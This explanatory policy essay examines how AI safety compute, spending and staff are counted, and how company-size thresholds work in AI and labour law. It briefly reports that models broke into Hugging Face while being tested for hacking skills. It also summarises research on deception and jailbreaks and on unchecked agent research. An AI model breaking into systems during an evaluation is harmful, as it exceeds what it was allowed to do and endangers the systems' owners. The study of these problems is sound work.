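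Whether an evaluation counts as safety compute depends on what the developer does with the results. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon is safety work if a bad result delays the release. If the developer runs a hacking test on five candidate models and keeps the most skilled one, the test has helped produce a model that is better at hacking. Evaluations can also be dangerous themselves. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested for hacking skills when they did it.

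The hardest case to classify is OpenAI's plan behind the pledge, which was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at a large scale. A system that can do alignment research at that level can presumably do other AI research too, so the training compute counted toward the safety pledge would also produce one of the most valuable capabilities an AI company could have.

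One way to separate the two effects is to check whether a safety score rises by more than general ability would predict. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Suppose three models have capability scores of 50, 60 and 70 and safety scores of 60, 66 and 72. A new model with a capability score of 80 should reach 78 on safety without any special effort. If it scores 84, only the six points above 78 need another explanation.

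This method can expose a weak benchmark, but it can't determine whether a given hour of computing counts as safety work, because a correlation across many models doesn't show what one technique did to one model. Some safety improvements may also result from greater ability, for example when a model stops doing accidental damage because it understands an instruction better.

Ren and colleagues tested the models of 2024, and no accepted method for dividing a project's compute between safety and capability seems to have emerged since. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes setting capability thresholds for the whole industry using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A developer could pass the first threshold only after showing that humans can still monitor its models. This would assess capability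 and safety separately in a finished model, but it doesn't establish how to classify the compute used in a training run.

### Why the label pays twice

Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude pure safety work from the compute they count toward a trigger threshold. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They want to avoid discouraging such work, since a developer just below a threshold could otherwise cross it by adding more refusal training.

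A safety quota would count safety work toward a required minimum. If a regulatory trigger also excluded that work, a developer would gain twice by labeling compute as safety, because the label would lower the total counted toward the trigger and raise the total counted toward the quota. For example, a project might use 12 × 10^25 operations, including 1.2 × 10^25 for pure safety work and 1.5 × 10^25 for preference training, which affects both safety and capabilities. In this example, the trigger is 10^26 operations and the quota is 20 percent of the project's compute.

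| Share of preference training counted as safety | Compute counted toward the trigger | Safety share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3 × 10^25 | 22.5% | Below the trigger, quota met |
| Half | 10.05 × 10^25 | 16.25% | Above the trigger, quota missed |
| None | 10.8 × 10^25 | 10% | Above the trigger, quota missed |

The developer does the same work in all three rows. If it is allowed to choose the label, it will choose the one in the first row, which exempts it from the duties that begin at the trigger and lets it meet the quota.

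Casper and colleagues would not allow this, since their exemption covers only activities that do not improve the model as a side effect. Preference training would therefore count in full. A quota could use the same strict test, which would put the developer in the last row, but the developer would then get no credit for honesty training, which may do more for safety than some of the pure safety work. A milder rule would let the developer use the safety label only once for the same work, so work credited to the quota would still count toward the trigger. The developer could then meet the quota with 22.5 percent but would have to report all 12 × 10^25 operations.

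### Can an auditor check the label?

To prevent mislabelling, Casper and colleagues want developers to give a rigorous, auditable justification for each exemption in their itemised reports. They admit safety and capability can't be cleanly separated. How well requiring these justifications works depends on the activity.

| Activity | What an auditor could check | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in a separate run | General test scores before and after | Yes, if they don't rise |
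| Preference training | General test scores before and after | No, if they rise |
| Weapons test | Whether the results helped to choose or improve the model | Yes, if they didn't |
| Interpretability | Whether later training used the findings | Unknown until then |

The before-and-after comparison is the most convincing check, but only if the auditor picks the tests. A developer could choose tests on which its model already scores close to 100 percent, so hardly any improvement would show. Normal variation between test runs could also hide small gains.

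The check also works best on a separate run, which gives developers an incentive to separate safety training from other fine-tuning. If refusal examples are part of a general fine-tuning run, the run as a whole improves the model and isn't exempt. Moving the examples into their own run makes that run exempt, even if mixing them in would have produced a safer model.

An interpretability finding may look harmless when an auditor exempts the compute used to produce it, then improve the next model months later. A regulator could add that compute to the later model's count, provided that somebody keeps track of which findings went into the model.

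An itemised report is much better than a single percentage. It would have exposed the vagueness of OpenAI's pledge, because the company would have had to state the total, the period and the work it was counting. To verify such a report, an auditor would also need training logs and internal test results. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress to require independent auditors with access like that of employees, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Auditors with that access could at least attempt these checks.

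### A third of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This is probably the best-known proposal for a safety share. It covers money instead of compute, so it includes salaries. But it has no rule for deciding what belongs in the budget, how to treat work with two purposes, or whether "ethical use" includes, for example, a product team's work on bias.

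Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on research staff, $1 billion on computing for experiments and $5 billion on training the models it sells. It spends $400 million of the staff budget and $300 million of the experiment budget on safety.

| What counts | Safety spending | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three items | $700 million | $8 billion | 8.75% |
| Without training the models it sells | $700 million | $3 billion | 23% |
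| The same, with $300 million of preference experiments as safety | $1 billion | $3 billion | 33% |

The lab raises its safety share from less than 9 percent to a third, without spending more on safety, by counting its largest training runs as production and its preference experiments as safety. The definition of the budget would therefore matter at least as much as the percentage.

No law in force appears to require AI developers to spend a fixed share on safety. The closest attempt is the Frontier AI Safety Act by California state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat. It would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and have it independently verified, according to radio station KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The October report doesn't give the percentage or specify whether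 "research" means money, compute or staff, and it is inconsistent about whether Becker had already introduced the bill.

AI companies' own proposals rely on other requirements. Amodei's essay calls for risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on how fast models may improve themselves. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the duties in a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The list includes safety plans, incident reports, and outside reviews, but no minimum share for safety.

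The framework behind Anthropic's draft would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If safety research counts as AI research, a lab with little revenue that spends $950 million could bring itself under the rules by adding $100 million of safety research. An exemption like that of Casper and colleagues would prevent this, but it would give a lab that spends $1.05 billion a reason to relabel $100 million of its ordinary research as safety research. The FRONTIER Act avoids that incentive for at least some safety work because its spending test includes money for securing and evaluating AI.

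The publication duty in Becker's bill may be more useful than the percentage requirement. If developers had to list their spending on refusal training, preference training, interpretability, evaluations and monitoring separately, people who disagree about what counts as safety could each add up the items they accept. If a developer then moved $300 million from one line to another, the change would be visible and an auditor could ask about it.

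## Safety staff at AI companies: why the counts disagree

People who want to know how seriously an AI company takes safety often count its safety staff instead of its computing power. Companies publish almost no figures, so outsiders work from online profiles, surveys and publications. They use such different counting rules that their results are hard to compare.

Suppose a company has 1,000 full-time employees. Twenty work only on safety, 40 spend half their time on it and 30 spend a quarter. Another 100 are security engineers, who protect the company's systems from intruders.

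| Counting rule | Safety staff | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialists | 20 | 2% |
| FTE | 20 + 20 + 7.5 = 47.5 | 4.75% |
| Headcount | 20 + 40 + 30 = 90 | 9% |
| Headcount with security | 90 + 100 = 190 | 19% |

A critic could accurately quote the 2 percent, and so could the company's press office with the 19 percent. The case for including security staff is that a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But security engineers also protect payroll and customer data, as they would at any software company. The percentage also depends on which employees are included in the total. If 500 of the employees are technical staff and the total includes only them, the FTE share doubles to 9.5 percent.

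### Profiles, surveys and papers

The leading AI labs declined to give Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson any staff figures, so she asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate them. Her column came out in March 2026 as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives an estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 percent.

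Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, including security. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). Bug hunters are often outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. The column describes all 373 as working full time on safety, but online profiles rarely show how people divide their time. Someone who spends half the week on safety may not mention it in their profile.

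OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people reduce AI risks as their day job. That may well be true. At the example company, an outsider who could identify only the 20 specialists would likewise count fewer safety staff than a manager who knew about all 90. But Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a number and explaining whom it includes.

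A formal survey of the companies produced little more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, asked how many FTE researchers and research engineers work on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, 20 to 30 for its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. The company preferred not to describe what the teams do, so the figure may include people who mostly make its models more useful. OpenAI listed seven subteams and projects and Anthropic named several teams, both without numbers. The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or xAI.

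The institute also mixes two counting rules in the question. It asks for FTEs but tells companies to count each person once, by primary team. The second rule stops a company from listing the same researcher on three teams, but it also excludes the 30 quarter-time employees in the example, whose main job is elsewhere. The 40 half-time employees have no obvious primary team, so the company could report anything from 20 to 60. Five of nine companies completed the survey for the institute's July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

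Counting only full-time technical safety researchers gives much smaller numbers. Rough estimates for 2025, inferred from each lab's research agenda and output, are about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is three times as high, though the company also grew between the two estimates. The smaller numbers leave out people who work on safety only some of the time, and there may be many of them.

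*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counts publications instead of relying on job descriptions. Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and Finke rounded each estimate to yes or no. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

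Finke acknowledges that the link between this measure and a company's priorities is doubtful. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a year. Commenters on Finke's article raised two further problems. The count missed safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog, which makes Anthropic's share too low. Labs also keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, which makes every lab's share too high. If the example company publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others but keeps 200 non-safety results secret, safety accounts for half of its publications but only 8 percent of its research.

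### Moving people between teams

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI had set up the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A spokesperson confirmed that the "six or seven" employees would do similar work in their new roles, according to Çıtak (2026) on the technology site Dataconomy.

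It isn't clear that the members of the OpenAI team were safety staff. TechCrunch, as quoted on the website Ftrain, said the team explained the company's mission to the public and to employees, but the link to the same article describes the team's focus as "safe and trustworthy AI development". Depending on which description a researcher uses, OpenAI lost either seven safety staff that month or none.

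Suppose the example company closes a safety team of seven and moves its members, all full-time specialists, to product teams.

| What the seven do next | On a safety team | FTE | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 20 | 47.5 | 90 |
| The same safety work | 13 | 47.5 | 90 |
| Half safety, half product work | 13 | 44 | 90 |
| Only product work | 13 | 40.5 | 83 |

The number of people on safety teams falls by a third in all three cases, even when nothing else changes. Headcount, by contrast, stays at 90 even after the seven have given up half of their safety work. Only the FTE count distinguishes all three cases, but outsiders can't calculate it. Spreading safety staff across the company can be a good idea, since someone who sits with the product team hears about problems earlier. But that person's new manager also has a product to ship, and can assign them other work.

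*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

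Adding the 150 engineers to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic would bring the total to 269. That would overstate the count, because reliability usually means keeping a service running, and Anthropic doesn't break the number down. The date of the count matters even more, since a count in May would probably have included most of these engineers and one in March would have included none. If each of them spent three months on the effort, they would add 37.5 FTEs to the yearly average.

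Unlike a change of team names, this transfer changed what people did. A count based on LinkedIn would probably have missed it, since few engineers rewrite their profiles for a temporary assignment. But a company facing a staffing minimum could arrange such a transfer just before an inspection. It would gain much less from doing so if the count were averaged over the year.

### How many researchers is an AI agent?

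Some safety research no longer needs a person at every step. In one experiment, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model. A group of AI agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, then closed 97 percent in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

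A company could report those agents as staff in several ways. Suppose a full-time week is 40 hours, the two researchers worked eight hours a day, and a researcher costs the company $240 an hour.

| Basis | Calculation | FTEs for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 800 ÷ 40 | 20 |
| Results | 112 hours × 97/23 = 472 hours | 12 |
| Cost | $18,000 ÷ $240 = 75 hours | 2 |
| People only | None | 0 |

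The second row assumes that every further percentage point takes the same effort, which is unlikely, because the last few are usually the hardest.

Counting hours would make a staffing minimum cheap to meet. Running the agents at this rate all year would cost about $940,000 and raise the example company from 47.5 to 67.5 safety FTEs. To be consistent, the company would also have to count the agents that do its other work. If those amount to 1,000 FTEs, safety's share is 67.5 out of 2,020, or 3.3 percent, which is lower than its share when no agents are counted.

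*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a larger study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives some idea of what such agents can replace. It tested agents on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the model's general abilities. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

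Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and they did worse than the agents. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

However, the comparison favored the agents, which could test a method, look at the score and try again, while the humans had only one attempt. If each of the 28 people used all eight hours, they worked 224 hours in total, less than six weeks for one person. The agents' advantage is still real, because they can try again at $22 an hour and researchers can't.

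The stronger reason not to count agents as staff is that the failures in the study, described in its title as well-characterized, were ones that somebody had already noticed and built a test for. Safety staff also look for failures that nobody has a test for yet, and tell executives when a release should wait. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone could therefore produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors spot, leaving the company confident in a model that isn't safe.

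By this argument, more agents create more work for people. If checking ten agent-hours takes one human hour, the 800 agent-hours require two full-time reviewers. A company with only one reviewer would leave half of the output unchecked, even though counting the agents would give it a high FTE total.

A rule that ignores agents has a drawback too, since it could make a company keep people on tasks that software does better. The simplest solution is to count the agents' work as compute, which is what the company pays for, and to count only the people who direct and check it as staff. Otherwise the same 800 hours could count toward both a staffing minimum and a compute pledge like OpenAI's.

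### "Appropriate" or a number

No AI law in force seems to require a particular number or share of safety staff. Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act in California would come closest if its percentage of research turned out to mean a percentage of researchers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have resources appropriate to that risk, including staff, money, information and computing power. The Code doesn't specify how many people are appropriate, or how to count someone who also has another job. It binds only the companies that sign it, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta to sign.

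"Appropriate" leaves room for judgement, which is useful when a lab may need 150 extra people in April and far fewer by July. A regulator can also consider how good the staff are and whether anyone listens to them. But the company makes the first judgement, and it will nearly always find its own resources appropriate. To disagree, the EU's AI Office would have to show that some other amount was needed. It has no agreed figure to cite, so it might only be able to make that case after an accident.

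A number would be easier to enforce, provided the rule also specifies how to count. If a regulator required 5 percent of employees to work on safety, the example company would pass by headcount but fail by FTE, at 4.75 percent. It could make up the missing 2.5 FTEs by having ten product engineers declare that they spend a quarter of their time on safety. Even if it passed honestly, it could fail the next year by hiring 200 salespeople, without losing any safety researchers. Requiring a fixed number of safety researchers would avoid that problem, but 50 researchers would be half the staff of a small lab and a tiny share of a large one.

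Staffing minimums work better for tasks that need someone present at all times. In the survey, OpenAI mentioned on-call rotations for AI incidents, and its new monitoring system depends on staff who can respond within half an hour. Covering one such post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 FTEs before holidays and illness. A regulator could reasonably require that much, because the figure follows from the hours that need covering. Nobody can do a similar calculation for how many people it takes to find out whether a model is deceptive.

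For research, an open standard is probably better, but only if companies have to show their figures. The AI Office could ask each company for the yearly hours of its full-time specialists, part-time contributors, security engineers and temporary transfers, with agent-hours listed separately. The example company would report 20, 27.5 and 100 FTEs for the first three groups. The regulator could choose which groups to add up, as with itemised safety spending.

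## Company size: part-time workers and partly owned firms

AI laws also count employees to determine company size. Here the staff limit is a trigger threshold, so a firm gains by counting fewer people. Lawmakers have dealt with part-time workers and partly owned firms for much longer in company-size rules, and economists have tried to measure what firms do to stay small.

### Relief for small firms in the AI Act

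The AI Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) some relief. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a yearly turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the SME limits. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets their limits at fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet within a separate limit. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the industry group ACT, lists the extension among the changes the group had asked for.

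| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documents | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Priority access to the AI Office's supervised test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit on most fines | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit on fines for banned practices | Yes | No |
| Simplified quality management | Only without partner or linked firms | No |

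Most of this concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for those systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

A single employee can greatly change the maximum fine. For most violations, the AI Act sets the limit at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs and small mid-caps. A firm with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million if it has 749 employees and €15 million if it has 750. For banned practices, the figures are €35 million and 7 percent, and only SMEs get the lower one. A firm with a turnover of €45 million then faces a maximum of €3.15 million if it has 249 employees and €35 million if it has 250.

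The financial limits can also produce odd results, because an SME has to meet only one of them. A lab with 200 employees, €2 billion worth of chips and no sales is an SME, unless counting its owners' staff puts it over the headcount limit. On a literal reading, its maximum fine would be 3 percent of its sales, which is zero. This SME relief doesn't apply to fines for providers of general-purpose models, which are in a separate article, but it would apply to fines over a high-risk AI system that the lab gave away.

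### Counting part-time work

The AI Act takes its definition of an SME from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). The Recommendation counts staff in annual work units, each equal to one person working full-time for a whole year. Part-time workers, seasonal workers and people who joined or left during the year count as fractions of a unit. The total, which the Recommendation calls a headcount, is an FTE count averaged over the year.

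Owner-managers count, and so do partners who regularly work in the firm and share in its profits. Apprentices and students on vocational training contracts do not count, and neither does time spent on maternity or parental leave. Suppose an AI firm has the following staff:

| Group | People on 31 December | Annual work units |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time all year | 200 | 200 |
| Half-time all year | 60 | 30 |
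| Full-time since 1 July | 40 | 20 |
| Apprentices | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 250 |

An SME must have fewer than 250, so this firm is just too large to qualify. If one of its full-time employees had taken six months of parental leave, the total would have been 249.5.

The Recommendation doesn't define how many hours make a full-time job. Someone who works 35 hours a week is one work unit in a firm where that is the normal week, but 0.875 in a firm with a 40-hour week. The staff count includes only people, so an AI company that uses software agents for most of its work could stay under the staff limit however much it produced. It would then lose SME status only if both its turnover and its balance sheet total exceeded their limits.

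A firm changes category only after it has been on the other side of a limit for two accounting periods in a row. An SME with 240, 260, 240 and 260 work units in four successive years remains an SME, but one with 240, 260 and 260 loses the status after the third year. A firm could try to exploit this by shrinking every other year, but it would have to bring down its average for the whole year.

The Commission's user guide to the definition makes an exception for takeovers. If a large company buys a majority of an SME, the SME can lose its status immediately, because the guide doesn't treat a change of owner as a temporary fluctuation.

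### An owner with 300 employees

Counting only a firm's own staff would let a large group qualify for relief through a small subsidiary. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the 2003 revision was meant to reduce abuse and keep firms backed by larger groups out of support schemes for SMEs. The Recommendation therefore sorts firms by ownership.

A firm is autonomous if no other company holds 25 percent or more of its capital or votes, and then only its own staff count. A company with a stake of at least 25 percent but no control is a partner enterprise, and its staff count in proportion to its stake. If a company has a majority of the firm's votes or controls it in another way, the two are linked enterprises, and all of the company's staff count. The same rules apply to companies in which the firm holds such stakes, so it has to add their staff too.

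Suppose an AI firm with 180 people has a corporate shareholder with 300.

| Shareholder's stake | Staff added | Total | Below 250? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 180 | Yes |
| 25% | 75 | 255 | No |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | No |
| 50% | 150 | 330 | No |
| 51% | 300 | 480 | No |

The total jumps twice, by 75 when the shareholder reaches 25 percent and by almost 150 when it gets a majority. If every stake counted proportionally, a 24 percent stake would bring the total to 252, which is already over the limit. Ignoring small stakes saves firms from finding out how many people every minor shareholder employs, but it also gives a shareholder a good reason to stop at 24 percent.

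Several such shareholders can together own most of the AI firm without adding to its total. Four unconnected companies with 10,000 employees each could own 24 percent apiece, and the total would still be 180. Giving a shareholder more votes than capital, or the reverse, doesn't avoid the count, because the larger percentage is used. With 24 percent of the capital and 40 percent of the votes, the shareholder in the example would add 120 people.

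Staff elsewhere in a shareholder's group also count in proportion to the stake. If the shareholder with 300 employees belongs to a group with another 5,000, a 30 percent stake adds 30 percent of 5,300, or 1,590 people, and brings the AI firm's total to 1,770. But if another company held 30 percent of the shareholder without controlling it, that company's staff wouldn't count.

Proportional attribution reduces disputes about control but doesn't end them. If a shareholder with 100 employees and a 40 percent stake counts as a partner, it adds 40 people to the AI firm's headcount, raising it from 180 to 220. If the shareholder also has a contract that gives it a dominant influence over the AI firm, all 100 count and the total is 280. The Recommendation at least lists what makes two firms linked: a majority of votes, the right to appoint most of the board, a dominant influence by contract or under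 the firm's articles, or an agreement with other shareholders that secures a majority. The US frontier AI laws, which add an affiliate's revenue in full or not at all, have no such list.

### Investors, universities and founders

Some owners can hold 25 percent or more of a firm without becoming partners: venture capital companies, universities, non-profit research centres, institutional investors such as regional development funds, and small local authorities. Wealthy individuals who regularly invest in start-ups ("business angels") are also exempt if their combined investment in the firm is less than €1.25 million.

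If a university with 5,000 employees owns 30 percent of the AI firm, the total therefore stays at 180 instead of rising to 1,680. The exception ends when the investor and the firm become linked, so if the university held 51 percent of the votes, the total would be 5,180. The rules are much stricter for other public bodies. A firm in which a ministry controls 25 percent can't be an SME, even if it has only ten employees.

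These exceptions probably matter a great deal to AI start-ups, many of which depend on venture capital or come out of universities. They matter most for simplified quality management, which the AI Act used to reserve for firms with fewer than ten people. The European Union has now opened it to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up with 12 people loses this option if a company with 20 employees buys 30 percent of it, even though adding 30 percent of the buyer's staff brings its headcount to only 18. The start-up keeps the option if a venture capital fund buys the same stake.

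Two companies owned by the same individual are linked only if they operate in the same market or in neighbouring ones, such as those of a supplier and its customer. If the founder of the AI firm also owns a restaurant chain with 400 employees, those employees don't count toward the AI firm's size unless a holding company owns both businesses.

The AI Act defines an SME by citing only Article 2 of the Recommendation's annex, which sets the size limits. It doesn't cite Articles 3 and 6, which contain the rules on owners. This omission gives a subsidiary of a large group only a weak argument for counting just its own staff, because the amending regulation's preamble refers to the definition in the annex as a whole, and a definition that ignored owners would defeat its purpose.

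Firms normally declare their own status. If a firm's shares are so widely spread that it can't tell who holds them, it may declare in good faith that no company owns 25 percent of it. Authorities can check these declarations, but they need both ownership and payroll records to do so.

### What remains of Colorado's exemption

Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower size limit. It regulated "deployers", businesses that use AI to help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or housing. According to the consultancy Buck, deployers with fewer than 50 FTEs could be exempt from running a risk management programme and assessing the system's impact. To qualify, they had to use the system as intended, make impact assessments available to residents, and not train it on their own data.

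Colorado's exemption required a deployer to stay below 50 FTEs the whole time it used the system. A shop with 45 FTEs that hired ten full-time workers for December would have lost the exemption that month. Under the EU rule, those ten workers would have added less than one annual work unit. The Colorado law also didn't define an FTE, and its definitions didn't mention affiliates, so a business could have argued that two subsidiaries with 40 FTEs each were both exempt.

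None of this mattered much in practice. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts how legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed the law to June 2026. One bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have broadened the FTE exemption. Another would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees, changing the threshold and counting employees instead of FTEs.

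Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no exemption based on staff numbers, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that small deployers no longer have an exemption. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

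The repeal also takes effect only in January, so the old exemption may technically remain in law for the second half of 2026. But when the replacement was signed, the state could not enforce the duties it exempts firms from. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had blocked enforcement on 27 April while the litigation continued.

The new law softens the loss of the exemption by dropping the risk management programmes and impact assessments for everyone. A landlord with three employees who uses software to score applicants will have to tell them about it, explain a rejection within 30 days and keep records for three years. Rejected applicants can ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may give small businesses some leeway. The new law's only FTE figure is in its budget, which assumes the state's Department of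 Law will need an extra 0.4 FTE.

### The Affordable Care Act counts 50 differently

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, contains the best-known American staff threshold. It requires large employers to offer insurance to their full-time employees or risk a penalty. An employer is large if it averaged at least 50 full-time employees, including full-time equivalents, in the previous calendar year.

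Anyone who works at least 30 hours a week, or 130 hours a month, is full-time. For everyone else, the employer adds up the hours worked each month, counting at most 120 per person, and divides the total by 120. A company with 35 employees on a 40-hour week and 30 part-time workers who each work 60 hours a month therefore adds 1,800 ÷ 120 = 15 FTEs to its 35 full-time employees, and the total of 50 makes it large. The EU's method instead divides by the hours of a full-time job, which is about 173 a month for a 40-hour week, so the part-time workers add only 10.4 work units, for a total of 45.4.

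The Act also combines companies under common ownership, but only at a much higher stake than in the EU. A parent and a subsidiary generally count as one employer if the parent owns at least 80 percent of the subsidiary. At that stake, two companies with 30 full-time employees each would generally count as one employer with 60. Extra rules can combine some service businesses at lower stakes.

| Parent's stake | EU total | Affordable Care Act total |
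|---|---|---|
| 24% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 39 | 30 |
| 51% | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 |

Part-time workers count toward the 50-employee threshold but not toward the penalty. In the original law, a large employer that offered no insurance could owe $2,000 a year for every full-time employee after the first 30. A company with 49 full-time employees owed nothing. Hiring one more could cost it $40,000 a year (20 × $2,000) on top of the new employee's wages.

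If a company with 50 full-time employees cuts everyone to 29 hours a week, just under the 30-hour threshold for full-time work, each works about 126 hours a month. The formula caps this at 120, so each still counts as one FTE. The company remains a large employer, but it owes no penalty because it has no full-time employees. To get below 50 FTEs this way, it would have to cut at least one person to below about 27.7 hours a week.

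### Missing firms in France

In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. For years, a firm that reached this size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for mass redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

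Normally, each firm size is slightly less common than the one below it, but the French data had more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. To estimate what this costs, the economists used a model in which better managers run larger firms unless a law gives them a reason not to. They inferred the cost of the duties from the surplus of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage above it, and estimated that it was about the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate, and at 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

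These estimates depend on whether the firms that report 49 employees are really that small. In *Under-reporting of Firm Size Around Size-dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu compared the numbers that firms declared with payroll records. They found that part of the pattern comes from firms that declare fewer employees than they have.

Suppose 100 firms would each employ 52 people if there were no threshold, and all of them report 49. If they really have 49 employees, 300 jobs are missing. If 60 of them actually have 52, only 120 jobs are missing, but those 60 firms are avoiding duties they owe. The published firm sizes are the same in both cases. The economic damage is smaller in the second case, and the remedy is to check reports against payrolls instead of raising the threshold.

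Even accurate payroll records can understate a firm's size, because a firm may split into two companies or replace employees with contractors while the same people do the same work. Aggregating the two companies' headcounts corrects for the split but not for the contractors. An incorrect headcount isn't always dishonest, because French laws used to count staff in several ways, and a firm could have 49 employees for one purpose and 51 for another.

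France has since made many of these counts more uniform. Under the PACTE law of 2019, a firm must reach a threshold for five calendar years in a row before the duties covered by the law begin. This spares growing firms from sudden costs, but a single year below the threshold restarts the count. With a threshold of 50 employees, a firm that has 55 for four years and 49 in the fifth could repeat the cycle forever without taking on those duties. The EU's two-year rule is harder to exploit this way because it delays the change for at most one additional year above the limit.

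### Part-time work after the Affordable Care Act

Studies disagree about whether the Affordable Care Act led employers to cut hours. In *Little Change Seen in Part-Time Employment as a Result of the Affordable Care Act* (2016), Asako Moriya, Thomas Selden and Kosali Simon used a large US household survey and found no meaningful increase in jobs just under 30 hours a week.

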